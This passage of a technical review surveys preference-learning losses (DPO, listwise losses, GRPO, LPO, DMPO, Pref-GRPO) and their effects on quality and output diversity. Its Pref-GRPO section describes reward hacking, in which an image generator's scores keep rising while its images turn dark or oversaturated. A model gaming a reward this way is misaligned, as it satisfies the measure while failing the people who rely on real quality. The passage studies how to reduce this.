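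The evidence from translation is clearer for fine distinctions. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that language models scoring translations one at a time often gave several the same top score despite large differences in quality. Under GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a group of identical scores. When Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the translations together, its average ranking accuracy rose from 56% to 70%, and from 51% to 89% on a set of idioms, slang and technical terms.

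On this harder set, the judge compared just two translations, one of them by a human expert, so the largest gain didn't require a longer list. The advantage was smaller for models trained as judges. One trained to rank groups averaged 64%, and a scalar model trained on pairs averaged 62%, although the gap was wider on the harder set, at 74% to 59%. So a scalar judge can learn fine distinctions from pairwise training.

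### Combining ratings with comparisons

Ratings are quick to give, but several good responses may all receive the top score. Comparisons can separate them, but they take more effort and don't show whether both responses are good or both are bad. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, combine the two by treating a rating as a comparison with an invisible item. That item's score, θ₀, is the point at which people are neutral. If *t* is the rating of response *a* and θ_a its score, then

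$$p(t)\propto g(t)\,e^{\,t(\theta_a-\theta_0)}$$

where *g* describes the rating scale. Comparisons use the same formula with another response in place of the neutral point, so both kinds of feedback inform one set of scores.

In Fageot and colleagues' first simulations, ratings and comparisons cost the same, and mixing them had no advantage. Mixing helped when comparisons cost more and accuracy mattered most for the best items. In that case, they spent part of the budget on ratings to find promising items and the rest mainly on comparisons between those items. In one experiment, where a comparison cost eight times as much as a rating, the correlation with the true scores, weighted toward the top, was about 0.6 with either format alone and over 0.9 with both. The result hardly changed as long as each format received at least 10% of the budget.

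This scheme could help with prompts that have many good answers, because it uses costly comparisons only where ratings no longer distinguish the responses. The neutral point also gives rewards a meaningful zero, which methods such as inverse probability scaling need and pairs alone can't provide. But the simulation had a budget equal to 100,000 ratings for only 100 items, far more than developers could spend on one prompt. It also assumed that each item has one true score. If half of all people love the toolkit and half dislike it, the combined model would estimate a middling score more precisely but still not show that people disagree.

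## Offline experiments that change the loss or the choice of pairs

In offline training, developers collect and label the candidate responses before training starts. They can then train models with different losses on the same responses and labels, which makes this the easiest setting for testing the form of the objective. Most such experiments report win rates, meaning how often a judge prefers the trained model's response to another response. A model that gives its one best answer every time can have an excellent win rate, so these results are mainly evidence about quality rather than diversity.

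### Seven losses on the same eight responses

In 2024, Liu and colleagues ran an early controlled comparison of seven losses on summarizing Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and giving helpful replies in conversations (AnthropicHH). They fine-tuned T5-large (770 million parameters) on example responses and sampled eight candidates per prompt from it. An 11-billion-parameter reward model labeled the candidates. It agreed with the human choice on 73% of held-out pairs for summaries and 70% for dialogue. All seven losses used the same candidates and a beta of 0.05, and the pairwise losses used every pair.

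The table shows how often the trained model's responses beat the example responses from the dataset. PaLM 2, a Google model that was not used for the labeling, judged the responses. The 95% confidence intervals extend about one point either way.

| Loss | Form | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Scalar | 39.9% | 22.0% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | Scalar | 49.3% | 25.7% |
| Softmax cross-entropy | Listwise | 58.6% | 28.9% |
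| Hinge | Pairwise | 67.2% | 42.1% |
| Logistic (DPO on all pairs) | Pairwise | 67.1% | 44.8% |
| List-MLE | Listwise | 67.1% | 43.3% |
| LambdaLoss | Listwise | 68.3% | 47.9% |

The scalar losses did worst and LambdaLoss did best, but results for the listwise losses covered most of the range. List-MLE did about as well as DPO on all pairs, and softmax cross-entropy did much worse. LambdaLoss clearly beat DPO on dialogue, but their confidence intervals overlap on summaries.

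The results fit a different division better, between the three weakest losses, which train the policy to match the label values, and the four strongest, which push responses apart according to their order. LambdaLoss, one of the four, uses the label values only to set the strength of the push. At the same beta, losses that keep pushing can move the policy further from the reference model. Part of their advantage may come from that extra movement, which could also reduce diversity. Liu and colleagues did not measure output diversity, so their results can't show whether it does.

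They attribute the weakness of the scalar losses to the lack of preference information, and the weakness of the softmax loss to the labels. Softmax works best when most labels are zero, as with clicks on search results, but here nearly all the responses were plausible. Squared error also had a disadvantage that other scalar losses need not share. The labels were average win rates, so their mean was 0.5. At a beta of 0.05, a target of 0.5 trains the policy to make an average candidate about 22,000 times more likely, and even the worst candidate has a positive target. Sigmoid cross-entropy leaves the probability of a response labeled 0.5 unchanged, and it did better than squared error on both tasks. Subtracting the mean from the labels would remove squared error's disadvantage, but the comparison didn't include that version.

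Liu and colleagues also varied the length of the list on the summarization task. Most losses improved when the list grew beyond two responses, but only LambdaLoss improved steadily with longer lists. LambdaLoss weights pairs of responses by their difference in labels and their difference in rank, and replacing either with a constant lowered the win rate.

Human raters compared one response from each of three T5-large models, trained with LambdaLoss, DPO and list-MLE. For summaries, they chose the LambdaLoss response 40% of the time, the DPO response 19% and the list-MLE response 16%, and otherwise had no preference. The average ratings were much closer, at 3.80, 3.63 and 3.67 out of 5, respectively. For dialogue, raters chose LambdaLoss 27% of the time and each of the other two 20%. When Liu and colleagues repeated the summary test with an 11-billion-parameter policy, LambdaLoss led DPO by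 only 27% to 25%.

A last test used human rankings of three responses from the OpenAssistant dataset, without a reward model. LambdaLoss won 27.1% of its comparisons with the example responses, and DPO won 25.5%. The test had only 155 prompts, so the difference is two and a half wins, counting a tie as half a win.

### Training on a ranking measure

In *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025) built a loss from normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure that search engines use to grade rankings. NDCG adds up the value of each item, counting items near the top more heavily, and divides by the total for the ideal order. It depends only on order, so it jumps when two items swap places and stays flat otherwise. Gradient training can't use such a function, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the sorting step with a smooth approximation.

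The exact measure reaches its best value as soon as the order is right. When the labels differ, the smooth version keeps improving as the scores move apart, because only very large gaps make the approximate sorting exact. This loss therefore has no finite target either, although its slope soon becomes tiny.

For each prompt, Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024) took eight responses from a pool of nine that contained four from the instruction dataset UltraFeedback and five from a fine-tuned Llama 3 model. ArmoRM, a scalar reward model, scored them all. The main comparison covers DPO with three ways of choosing pairs, the hinge loss, LambdaLoss, list-MLE and two approximations of NDCG. The first version of the paper, *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, gives results for Mistral-7B as win rates against the same model before preference training. The average covers AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions,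 and three other tests, one of which uses ArmoRM as the judge.

| Loss | AlpacaEval | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, best response against worst | 74.8% | 67.4% |
| DPO, best response against each of the others | 86.7% | 79.2% |
| DPO, all pairs | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Hinge, all pairs | 83.3% | 79.3% |
| List-MLE | 83.5% | 79.4% |
| LambdaLoss | 86.1% | 80.7% |
| NDCG, approximate ranks | 85.8% | 77.5% |
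| NDCG, approximate sorting (their method) | 87.5% | 80.9% |

The largest improvement came from training DPO on seven pairs from each list instead of one, which raised its average by 12 points with the logistic loss unchanged. The losses that used all eight responses differed by at most 3.4 points, with one approximation of NDCG scoring highest and the other lowest.

The advantage of listwise over pairwise losses here depends on how LambdaLoss is classified. The 2024 version classifies it as pairwise, and the published version classifies it as listwise. On the Mistral averages, the best listwise loss beats the best pairwise one by 0.14 points if LambdaLoss counts as pairwise and by 1.6 points if it counts as listwise. With Qwen2-0.5B, a much smaller model, the new loss averaged 60.2%, compared with 58.7% for DPO on all pairs.

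When Zhao and colleagues made their approximation of NDCG closer, the win rate fell. They suggest that several good responses often have similar labels, and that forcing them into a strict order can lower the probability of some of them. If so, a looser approximation would help diversity as well as quality, but the experiment measured only win rates. The closer approximation also has more flat regions, where the policy learns nothing, and this could also explain the fall.

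### Ranked choices from a list of five

Tang and Feng tested the choice models from the previous section on UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts. They sampled five responses per prompt from the model they were going to train and scored them with a Skywork reward model. The pairwise methods used the best and worst of the five. The ranked-choice methods used the top two in order, with the other three as the alternatives.

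The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. AlpacaEval 2 compares the responses with GPT-4 Turbo's, and its adjusted figure corrects for judges' preference for long answers. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 technical prompts, and the table lists its results separately for two judges.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Adjusted for length | Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1-mini | Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini | Training hours |
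|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% | 25.9% | 1.5 |
| Mallows, best against worst | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% | 27.4% | 1.5 |
| Plackett-Luce, best two of five | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% | 24.9% | 3.5 |
| Mallows, best two of five | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% | 25.8% | 3.5 |

In the first column, the ranked-choice version of the Mallows model leads DPO by almost 13 points. Two thirds of that lead comes from replacing the logistic loss with the Mallows loss on the same pairs, without using lists. Adding the other three responses contributes the remaining 4.3 points but more than doubles the training time. After the correction for length, the total lead shrinks to 0.7 points. On Arena-Hard, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, the lead disappears and the pairwise Mallows loss has the highest score of the four.

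The results for other models are mixed too. On Gemma-2-9B-it, the ranked-choice method scored 60.9% on Arena-Hard and DPO scored 59.9%. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, both scored about 17%, while SimPO, a pairwise method without a reference model, scored 19.3%.

Once the winner has a large lead, the Mallows loss pushes down the second-best response about as hard as DPO does. For a pair, the Mallows gradient is proportional to σ(g)σ(−g), where *g* is the winner's lead in implicit reward, and the DPO gradient is proportional to σ(−g). When the winner leads by 5, both factors are about 0.007, so both losses keep widening the gap at nearly the same slow rate. But when the winner trails by 5, DPO's factor is 0.99 and the Mallows factor is still about 0.007. The Mallows loss therefore gives little weight to pairs whose labels strongly contradict the policy, which may be useful when the labels contain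 errors.

Tang and Feng also varied how much of the ranking the loss used. With five responses, learning only the best one gave a win rate of 51.2% on AlpacaEval 2, while learning the best two, three or four in order gave 53.0%, 52.6% and 51.1%. The standard errors are about 1.7 points, so these results show no clear benefit from the order of the lower responses. They also don't show whether that order helped the model keep more kinds of answer, because none of these benchmarks measures variety.

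Tang and Feng's result for DPO on many pairs contradicts the two earlier studies. When they split each ranked choice into all the pairs it implies, DPO's win rate fell from 40.2% to 38.5%, and its length-adjusted win rate fell from 41.2% to 33.0%. Training took 11.5 hours instead of 1.5. Ranking the best two of five responses implies seven pairs, so the extra time suggests that each pair became a separate training example. The policy would then have trained on the same responses repeatedly, much as InstructGPT's reward model did when it overfitted on shuffled comparisons. Liu and colleagues avoided this by summing the loss over all the pairs from one prompt in a single step. Whether it helps to use every pair may therefore depend on how the training batches group them.

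### Lists of images

In *Towards Better Optimization For Listwise Preference in Diffusion Models*, Bai, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose Diffusion-LPO, which trains an image generator to prefer each image over all the images ranked below it. They report that it consistently beat pairwise DPO baselines on visual quality and agreement with preferences in tests of text-to-image generation, image editing and personalized preferences.

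Wang and colleagues' method, Diffusion LAIR, uses reward scores instead of ranks. They trained two versions of Stable Diffusion, SD1.5 and the larger SDXL, on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about a million labeled image pairs. The pairs come from only about 59,000 prompts, so they could merge pairs with the same prompt into lists of up to 30 images. They discarded the human labels and scored every image with PickScore, a reward model.

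On a standard set of prompts, LAIR raised SD1.5's average score from ImageReward, a different reward model, from 0.17 to 0.81. Diffusion-DPO, the pairwise baseline, reached 0.35, and InPO, the best of the other methods, reached 0.72. On SDXL the scores were closer, at 1.10 for LAIR and 1.07 for Diffusion-DPO. On GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right colors and numbers, LAIR scored 51.4% with SD1.5 and 59.2% with SDXL, compared with 43.3% and 57.2% for Diffusion-DPO.

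These comparisons don't isolate the effect of lists. For most of the competing methods, Wang and colleagues used models that other researchers had already trained, so the labels, training settings and loss all differed. Extra computation probably doesn't explain the lead, since they cite estimates that standard baselines need up to nearly five times as many GPU hours as their method on SDXL.

LAIR's own ablations are better controlled, because they change one part of the method at a time. In a test with only 100 prompts, SD1.5 scored 0.72 on ImageReward with lists of two images, 0.74 with eight, 0.79 with sixteen and 0.75 with thirty. LAIR with lists of two was still far ahead of the published Diffusion-DPO model, so most of its advantage can't come from long lists.

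A second ablation kept the lists and removed information from the scores:

| Training signal for SD1.5 | ImageReward |
|---|---|
| RankDPO, another method based on ranks | 0.40 |
| LAIR with ranks only, evenly spaced | 0.58 |
| LAIR with the winner only | 0.78 |
| LAIR with full scores | 0.81 |

Training only on which image was best, which gives the second-best image the same target as the worst, worked almost as well as training on every score. Training on the complete ranking without scores did considerably worse, so distinguishing between more images doesn't help if the spacing between their targets is arbitrary. The full scores gave the best results on all five reward models in the evaluation, by small margins, and the results held up fairly well when Wang and colleagues added random noise to the scores.

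Wang and colleagues generated five images per prompt and averaged their scores. This average is a poor test of what happens to the second-best image, because five near-copies of one excellent image would score as well as five different excellent images. Wang and colleagues report no measure of diversity, although they could have calculated one from the differences among the five images.

### The same loss with different pairs

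Developers who keep the logistic loss still have to decide which responses to pair. Zhao and colleagues' three selections treat a good runner-up in very different ways. At the start of training, all implicit rewards are zero, so every pair pushes its winner up and its loser down with equal strength. Counting the pushes for the four gifts gives the following totals:

| Pairs | Fern | Houseplant | Toolkit | Van |
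|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Best against each of the others | +3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| All pairs | +3 | +1 | −1 | −3 |

If the fern is paired with each of the other responses, training pushes the houseplant down as much as the moving van. If all pairs are used, training pushes the houseplant up. Yet the average win rates on Mistral-7B were similar, at 79.2% for the first selection and 78.3% for the second. Zhao and colleagues conclude that variety among losing responses matters more than variety among winning ones. That may be right for quality, but win rates don't measure whether a model keeps the houseplant as a possible response.

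Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, choose pairs with diversity in mind. Their method, DivPO, works as follows:

1. Sample a pool of responses to the prompt and score each one with a reward model.
2. Use the scores to separate a group of good responses from a group of poor ones.
3. Take the most unusual response in the good group as the winner. A response can count as unusual because the model rarely produces it, because its words are rare in the pool, or because a model judge considers it different.
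4. Take the most common kind of response in the poor group as the loser.
5. Train on this pair with the ordinary DPO loss.

Suppose that, of ten sampled responses, six suggest a fern, one suggests a toolkit and three suggest a moving van. The usual selection pairs a fern as the preferred response with a van as the rejected one, which makes the most common suggestion even more common. DivPO pairs the toolkit with a van instead. The label is still accurate, since people would prefer the toolkit to the van 93% of the time. DivPO only changes which accurate comparisons the policy learns from.

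Lanchantin and colleagues report that DivPO made the attributes of invented characters 45.6% more diverse and stories 74.6% more diverse, with win rates similar to those of standard methods. DivPO uses pairs, hard labels and a loss with no finite target, so none of these necessarily reduces diversity. Slocum and colleagues' results with Soft Preference Learning, which also trains on pairs but changes the loss instead of how pairs are selected, support the same conclusion.

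A listwise loss could use the same idea as DivPO if its labels gave extra credit to unusual good responses, so DivPO's success doesn't show that pairs are better than lists for diversity. The method also depends on its quality threshold. If the threshold is too low, the most unusual response that passes may be unusual because something is wrong with it.

Selecting pairs also doesn't stop the logistic loss from pushing the model toward the winners. If the toolkit beats the van in a fixed dataset and the fern never appears as a winner, long training can turn a model that always suggests ferns into one that always suggests toolkits. Sampling a new pool during training would counteract this, because the fern would become the unusual good answer once toolkits became common.

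## Reinforcement learning experiments with scores, win rates and lists

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates new responses throughout training, so each update can use the policy's current outputs. Many recent experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. GRPO compares each response's score with those of the others in its group, so it isn't clearly scalar, pairwise or listwise.

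### How GRPO turns scores into comparisons

One round of GRPO works as follows:

1. The policy samples a group of responses to one prompt, often eight.
2. A reward model, or a program that checks answers, gives each response a score.
3. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the response's advantage.
4. An update raises the probability of every token in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it in responses with a negative one.
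5. A clipping rule stops pushing a token once its probability has moved about 20% in the intended direction. Developers can also add the usual KL penalty toward the reference model.

The reward in GRPO is scalar, because a judge can score each response without seeing the others. But adding a constant to every score, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. With two responses, the better one gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, whether the scores are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.51 and 0.49. GRPO with groups of two therefore trains on pairs with hard labels.

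In larger groups, the advantages depend on the spacing of the scores. The four gifts, with scores of 2.0, 1.8, 1.6 and −1.0, get advantages of 0.74, 0.57, 0.41 and −1.72, so GRPO encourages all three good gifts and discourages the van. Once the policy stops suggesting vans, a group might contain only the other three. Their advantages are then 1.22, 0 and −1.22, so GRPO discourages the toolkit as strongly as it encourages the fern. GRPO first separates good answers from bad ones and then, with the same scores, starts separating the good ones from each other.

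### A target for every group

Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Listwise Policy Optimization*, showed that a GRPO update is also a small step toward a target distribution over the group. They give each response a share that depends on how much its probability has changed since the policy sampled it:

$$P_k=\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},\qquad s_k=\log\frac{\pi(y_k\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_k\mid x)}$$

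Here π_old is the policy that produced the samples. Before the update nothing has changed, so each of eight responses has a share of 1/8. The target is the softmax of the advantages:

$$w_k=\frac{e^{A_k}}{\sum_j e^{A_j}}=\frac{e^{R_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{R_j/\tau}}$$

where *R* is the score, *A* the advantage and τ a temperature, which for GRPO equals the group's standard deviation. Qu and colleagues proved that GRPO's first gradient step is exactly the step that reduces the reverse KL divergence, KL(P ‖ w). In later steps on the same samples, the match is only approximate.

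Suppose four of eight responses are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Each correct response has a target share of e/(4e + 4e⁻¹), or about 0.22, and each wrong one has a target share of about 0.03.

Other methods in the GRPO family differ mainly in the temperature. Dr.GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which amounts to a temperature of 1, and MaxRL divides by the mean reward. The table shows the total target share of the correct responses in a group of eight.

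| Method | Temperature | 1 correct | 4 correct | 7 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Standard deviation | 75% | 88% | 99% |
| Dr.GRPO | 1 | 28% | 73% | 95% |
| MaxRL | Mean reward | 99.8% | 88% | 96% |

All three methods give equally good responses equal shares, but each share measures the change in a single response's probability. If three of the four correct responses suggest a fern and one suggests a toolkit, reaching the target would multiply the probability of each by the same factor, so the ratio of fern to toolkit suggestions would stay the same.

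Small differences in score can have large effects because the standard deviation shrinks as the group becomes more uniform. In a group of seven ferns scoring 2.0 and one houseplant scoring 1.8, the standard deviation is only 0.066. GRPO's target favors each fern over the houseplant by about 20 to 1, although people prefer the fern only 55% of the time. With a temperature of 1, the target would favor each fern by 1.2 to 1.

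### Forward and reverse projections

Listwise Policy Optimization (LPO) explicitly computes the shares P and the target w and minimizes a divergence between them. Its forward version minimizes KL(w ‖ P), so the gradient pushes each response in proportion to w − P. In the example, each correct response starts with a push of 0.22 − 0.125 = 0.095, and each wrong one with an equal push in the opposite direction. The pushes shrink to zero as the shares approach the target, whereas GRPO keeps pushing until clipping stops it.

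The reverse version minimizes KL(P ‖ w). Qu and colleagues show that this is the same as maximizing reward within the group, with a bonus for spreading the shares evenly. The forward version penalizes dropped responses more heavily, since its loss grows without limit as the share of any response with a positive target approaches zero.

With right-or-wrong rewards, however, this difference can't affect the first update. The pushes within a group add up to zero, every correct response gets the same push, and so does every wrong one. That leaves only one possible direction. The methods can differ only in how hard they push on each prompt, as the total push toward correct responses shows:

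| Correct responses out of eight | GRPO and reverse LPO | Forward LPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

Forward LPO gives a prompt with one correct response about five times as much weight as a prompt with seven, while GRPO weights them equally. This emphasis on hard problems could raise pass@k (the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct) even if Forward LPO does nothing specific to keep answers varied.

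*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) and *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (2026) use the same kind of target. The first standardizes the scores within the group and fits the softmax target by cross-entropy, so its update also vanishes once the policy matches the target. The second applies the idea to image generation and robot control. Candidates with similar rewards get similar target probabilities, but according to the paper, a strong enough preference setting approaches winner-take-all.

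### LPO against GRPO with the same targets

Qu and colleagues trained models on number puzzles, mathematics, programming and geometry, with eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty toward the reference model. They paired each LPO run with a GRPO, Dr.GRPO or MaxRL run at the same temperature, so that both had the same target but moved toward it differently.

On the training curves, forward LPO beat its baseline on single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) in 13 of 15 comparisons and on pass@k in all 15. Reverse LPO beat its baseline in 13 comparisons on pass@1 and 11 on pass@k. The final mathematics results are less uniform. In the table, pass@1 is an average over six benchmarks, and pass@k is an average over the four benchmarks with several sampled answers, where *k* is 4 or 32.

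| Method | 1.7B model, pass@1 | 1.7B model, pass@k | 8B model, pass@1 | 8B model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.0% | 40.2% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 42.1% | 47.6% | 54.5% |
| Forward LPO, GRPO's target | 35.3% | 46.1% | 50.3% | 58.3% |
| Reverse LPO, GRPO's target | 35.0% | 42.3% | 48.7% | 56.5% |
| Dr.GRPO | 32.2% | 42.2% | 49.1% | 60.4% |
| Forward LPO, Dr.GRPO's target | 33.4% | 42.5% | 49.5% | 59.4% |
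| Reverse LPO, Dr.GRPO's target | 32.9% | 43.9% | 47.7% | 56.9% |
| MaxRL | 32.4% | 42.8% | 48.6% | 58.2% |
| Forward LPO, MaxRL's target | 35.0% | 45.6% | 50.5% | 63.1% |
| Reverse LPO, MaxRL's target | 33.6% | 45.0% | 50.6% | 60.3% |

Forward LPO has the higher pass@k in five of the six pairs. The exception is on the 8B model, where Dr.GRPO beats both versions of LPO. On that model, switching from GRPO to Dr.GRPO raised pass@k by 5.9 points, a larger gain over GRPO than either version of LPO achieved. The sharpness of the target may therefore matter as much as the way the policy approaches it, although Dr.GRPO also treats response length differently.

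Forward LPO's lead of 3.8 points over GRPO on the 8B model comes from a single benchmark, the AMC23 set of competition problems, where Forward LPO's pass@32 was 95.1% and GRPO's was 79.1%. GRPO did slightly better on both AIME sets, which are harder.

Pass@k also rises when a model becomes more accurate, so the clearest sign of preserved variety is a higher pass@k at the same pass@1. When Qu and colleagues trained a 14B model on a larger dataset, reverse LPO matched GRPO on pass@1 and did better on pass@k. Both versions of LPO also generally kept higher entropy than their baselines during training, though some of that entropy may only be variation in wording.

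The theory predicts that GRPO and reverse LPO should behave identically when each batch gets only one update. Qu and colleagues tested this on the number puzzles, and the two training curves were almost identical. Forward LPO still learned faster early on and reached a higher pass@k. Because each batch got only one update, much of this advantage probably comes from the extra weight on hard prompts. The rewards weren't strictly binary, since a wrong answer in the correct format earned 0.1.

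In the main experiments, each round had two updates, so differences between GRPO and reverse LPO could arise only in the second. Yet their pass@1 scores on the 1.7B model differ by 2.5 points. Small differences can add up over many rounds, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain part of the gap.

Another experiment kept LPO's target but removed the comparison between responses. This pointwise version raises each response's log-probability in proportion to its target share, so in the example it pushes correct responses up by 0.22 and wrong ones up by 0.03. On mathematics with the 1.7B model, it did far worse than both LPO and GRPO. An update therefore benefits from weighing each response against the others, which GRPO already does by subtracting the mean from scalar rewards.

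### What a sampled group can't protect

A policy that covers every good response in each group can still become narrow, because each round's target starts from the latest policy. Qu and colleagues analyzed an ideal version of their method that updates all possible responses exactly. After *t* rounds, the policy is

$$\pi_t(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{\,tR(y)/\tau}$$

and as *t* grows, its average reward approaches the maximum. This is the optimum of the KL-penalized objective with beta equal to τ/t. In the four-gift example at a temperature of 1, ten rounds therefore narrow the policy as much as a beta of 0.1, which puts the fern at 87%, and after a hundred rounds the policy almost always suggests the fern. Every round had a moderate target that included the houseplant and the toolkit.

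Like the KL-penalized optimum, the ideal limit is harmless when answers are simply right or wrong, because the correct ones keep their original proportions. But real training uses small samples, and a response outside the sampled group has no target share. If 4% of the policy's responses suggest a toolkit, 72% of groups of eight contain no toolkit. In those groups, forward KL can't preserve the probability of toolkits, and raising the probability of ferns may lower it. Even in the other groups, the guarantee applies only to how much the probabilities of the sampled texts change relative to each other in that round.

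Forward KL toward the reference model works differently because its samples come from the original model. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li and colleagues compare it to making the model rehearse what it knew before training, including answers it no longer produces. They found several styles of solution with forward KL and only one with reverse KL. But the extra coverage isn't always useful. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports better mathematics results with reverse KL toward the reference model, probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than the task needed.

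Qu and colleagues used neither penalty. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) concludes that diversity keeps declining during training without a KL penalty. With a KL penalty, a reasonably capable model keeps some of its original diversity but reaches lower training accuracy. LPO's higher entropy may therefore slow the decline in diversity without stopping it.

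### Distribution matching and solution quality

In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li and colleagues add a distribution-matching term to the GRPO loss and call the result Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO). The target distribution is again a softmax of the rewards in the group. The policy's distribution over the group is a softmax of the responses' average log-probabilities per token, and the added term is the mean squared difference between the two distributions.

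DMPO compares the probabilities of answers, while LPO compares how much those probabilities have changed. If two answers in the same group, a fern and a toolkit, have equal rewards, LPO's target keeps their current ratio, while DMPO's moves their average token probabilities closer together. In principle, DMPO could therefore make a rare good answer more common.

The effect depends on the temperature, which they set to 1/15. Two solutions with rewards of 1.0 and 0.8 then have targets in a ratio of 20 to 1, so the term mainly protects solutions that are almost equally good. At a temperature of 1/20, DMPO's advantage over GRPO disappeared.

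Li and colleagues used squared error in place of forward KL because they feared that forward KL's gradient could explode as a response's share approaches zero. Their formula does divide by that share, but the division cancels when the gradient passes through the softmax, so LPO's forward KL gradient stays bounded. The squared-error gradient instead shrinks with the share, so it is weakest for responses the policy has almost stopped producing.

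DMPO was tested on ten types of optimization problem, such as finding a short route through a set of cities. Each has many valid solutions of different quality. The quality ratio compares a solution with one from a standard algorithm and counts invalid solutions as zero.

| Problems | GRPO, quality ratio | DMPO, quality ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 40.1% | 43.9% |
| Visual | 38.4% | 43.1% |

Li and colleagues inferred diversity from these results rather than measuring it directly. They argue that a policy stuck on one kind of solution will often produce valid solutions but rarely excellent ones. That may be true, but a policy that always gives the same excellent solution would have an even higher quality ratio.

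Li and colleagues also sampled up to 16 solutions per problem. GRPO's success rate rose from 54.7% with one sample to 96.0% with sixteen, while its quality ratio leveled off at 51.9%. DMPO's success rate rose from 57.7% to 97.9%, and its quality ratio rose from 25.9% to 58.3%. They take this as evidence that DMPO keeps more kinds of good solution. But GRPO's success rate couldn't have risen so far if the policy had given one fixed answer to each problem. DMPO's advantage is that its samples include better solutions. Its quality ratio of 25.9% with one sample is hard to reconcile with the 43.1% in the main results.

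DMPO had lower entropy than GRPO during training, and Li and colleagues interpret this as "structured diversity" with less random variation. They could have checked this interpretation by counting the different valid solutions to each problem, since a program already verifies every answer.

Training with the matching term but without the GRPO loss also improved little on GRPO, scoring 38.5% on the visual problems against GRPO's 38.4%, so the gain came from combining the two. On six mathematics benchmarks, DMPO's average accuracy was 44.5% and GRPO's was 42.5%, which is again evidence about quality.

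### Win rates in place of scores

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator using comparisons instead of scores. For each prompt, the generator produces a group of images, and a judge compares every pair. An image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins, and GRPO then standardizes these win rates as usual.

Wang and colleagues wanted to address reward hacking, in which scores keep rising while the images get worse. With one scoring model, the images drifted toward an unnaturally dark style. With another, they became badly oversaturated after about 160 training steps. Wang and colleagues attribute this to an "illusory advantage". Similar images get almost identical scores, and dividing by the tiny standard deviation of those scores turns negligible differences into large advantages.

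They argue that win rates help because they are more spread out than scores. But GRPO divides both by their standard deviation, so the win rates of eight images in a strict order always give advantages from 1.53 to −1.53, even if the images are nearly identical. Win rates do limit how large an advantage one image can get. If one image scores far above seven others that are nearly but not exactly equal, its advantage is about 2.65 with scores but only 1.53 with win rates. A flaw in the scoring model that gives some images extreme scores therefore has less influence, which may explain why win rates reduced the hacking.

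Hard win rates can give good runners-up lower advantages. The table shows the four gifts' advantages when the reward is a score, a win rate from one hard comparison per pair, or an average win probability under the Bradley-Terry model.

| Gift | Scores | Hard win rates | Win probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fern | 0.74 | 1.34 | 0.78 |
| Houseplant | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Toolkit | 0.41 | −0.45 | 0.36 |
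| Van | −1.72 | −1.34 | −1.71 |

With hard win rates, an update lowers the toolkit's probability, even though people prefer the fern to the toolkit only 60% of the time. Win probabilities also come from comparisons, but they give almost the same advantages as the scores. As with the offline losses, choosing between hard and soft labels matters more here than choosing between scores and comparisons.

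Wang and colleagues ran an ablation that changed the form of the reward but kept the judge's information the same. They took scores from UnifiedReward, which rates one image at a time, and converted them into win rates by comparing the scores within each group. UniGenBench, which they created, and GenEval both test how well images match the prompt.

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
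| Before training | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates from the same scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from a pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Most of the improvement on UniGenBench came from changing the judge. Converting the scores into relative comparisons added 0.7 points, and switching to a judge that sees both images added another 5.1. Wang and colleagues call relative comparison the key stabilizing factor, and the converted scores did noticeably reduce the drift toward dark images. The new judge kept its advantage when they randomly reversed 10% of its decisions, with the UniGenBench score falling only to 67.92. Comparing every pair of images took 7 seconds per training step, while scoring each image took 3 seconds.

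Keeping the images from all turning dark preserves some stylistic variety, but Wang and colleagues judged this by looking at examples. They generated four images per test prompt and averaged their scores, but did not measure how much the images differed.

### Pairwise rewards for role-play

Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, measured output diversity. They trained small models to answer questions in the voice of a given character, a task where many responses can be good.

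The method samples eight responses and splits them at random into four pairs. A model judge compares each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If it picks the same response both times, the winner gets a positive reward, which is larger for shorter responses, and the loser gets a negative one. If its choice changes with the order, the method leaves both responses out of the update.

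Dropping these pairs keeps some nearly equal responses from being counted as losses, because a judge with no clear preference may favor whichever response comes first. But if the judge chooses consistently, half the responses lose, even when all eight are good.

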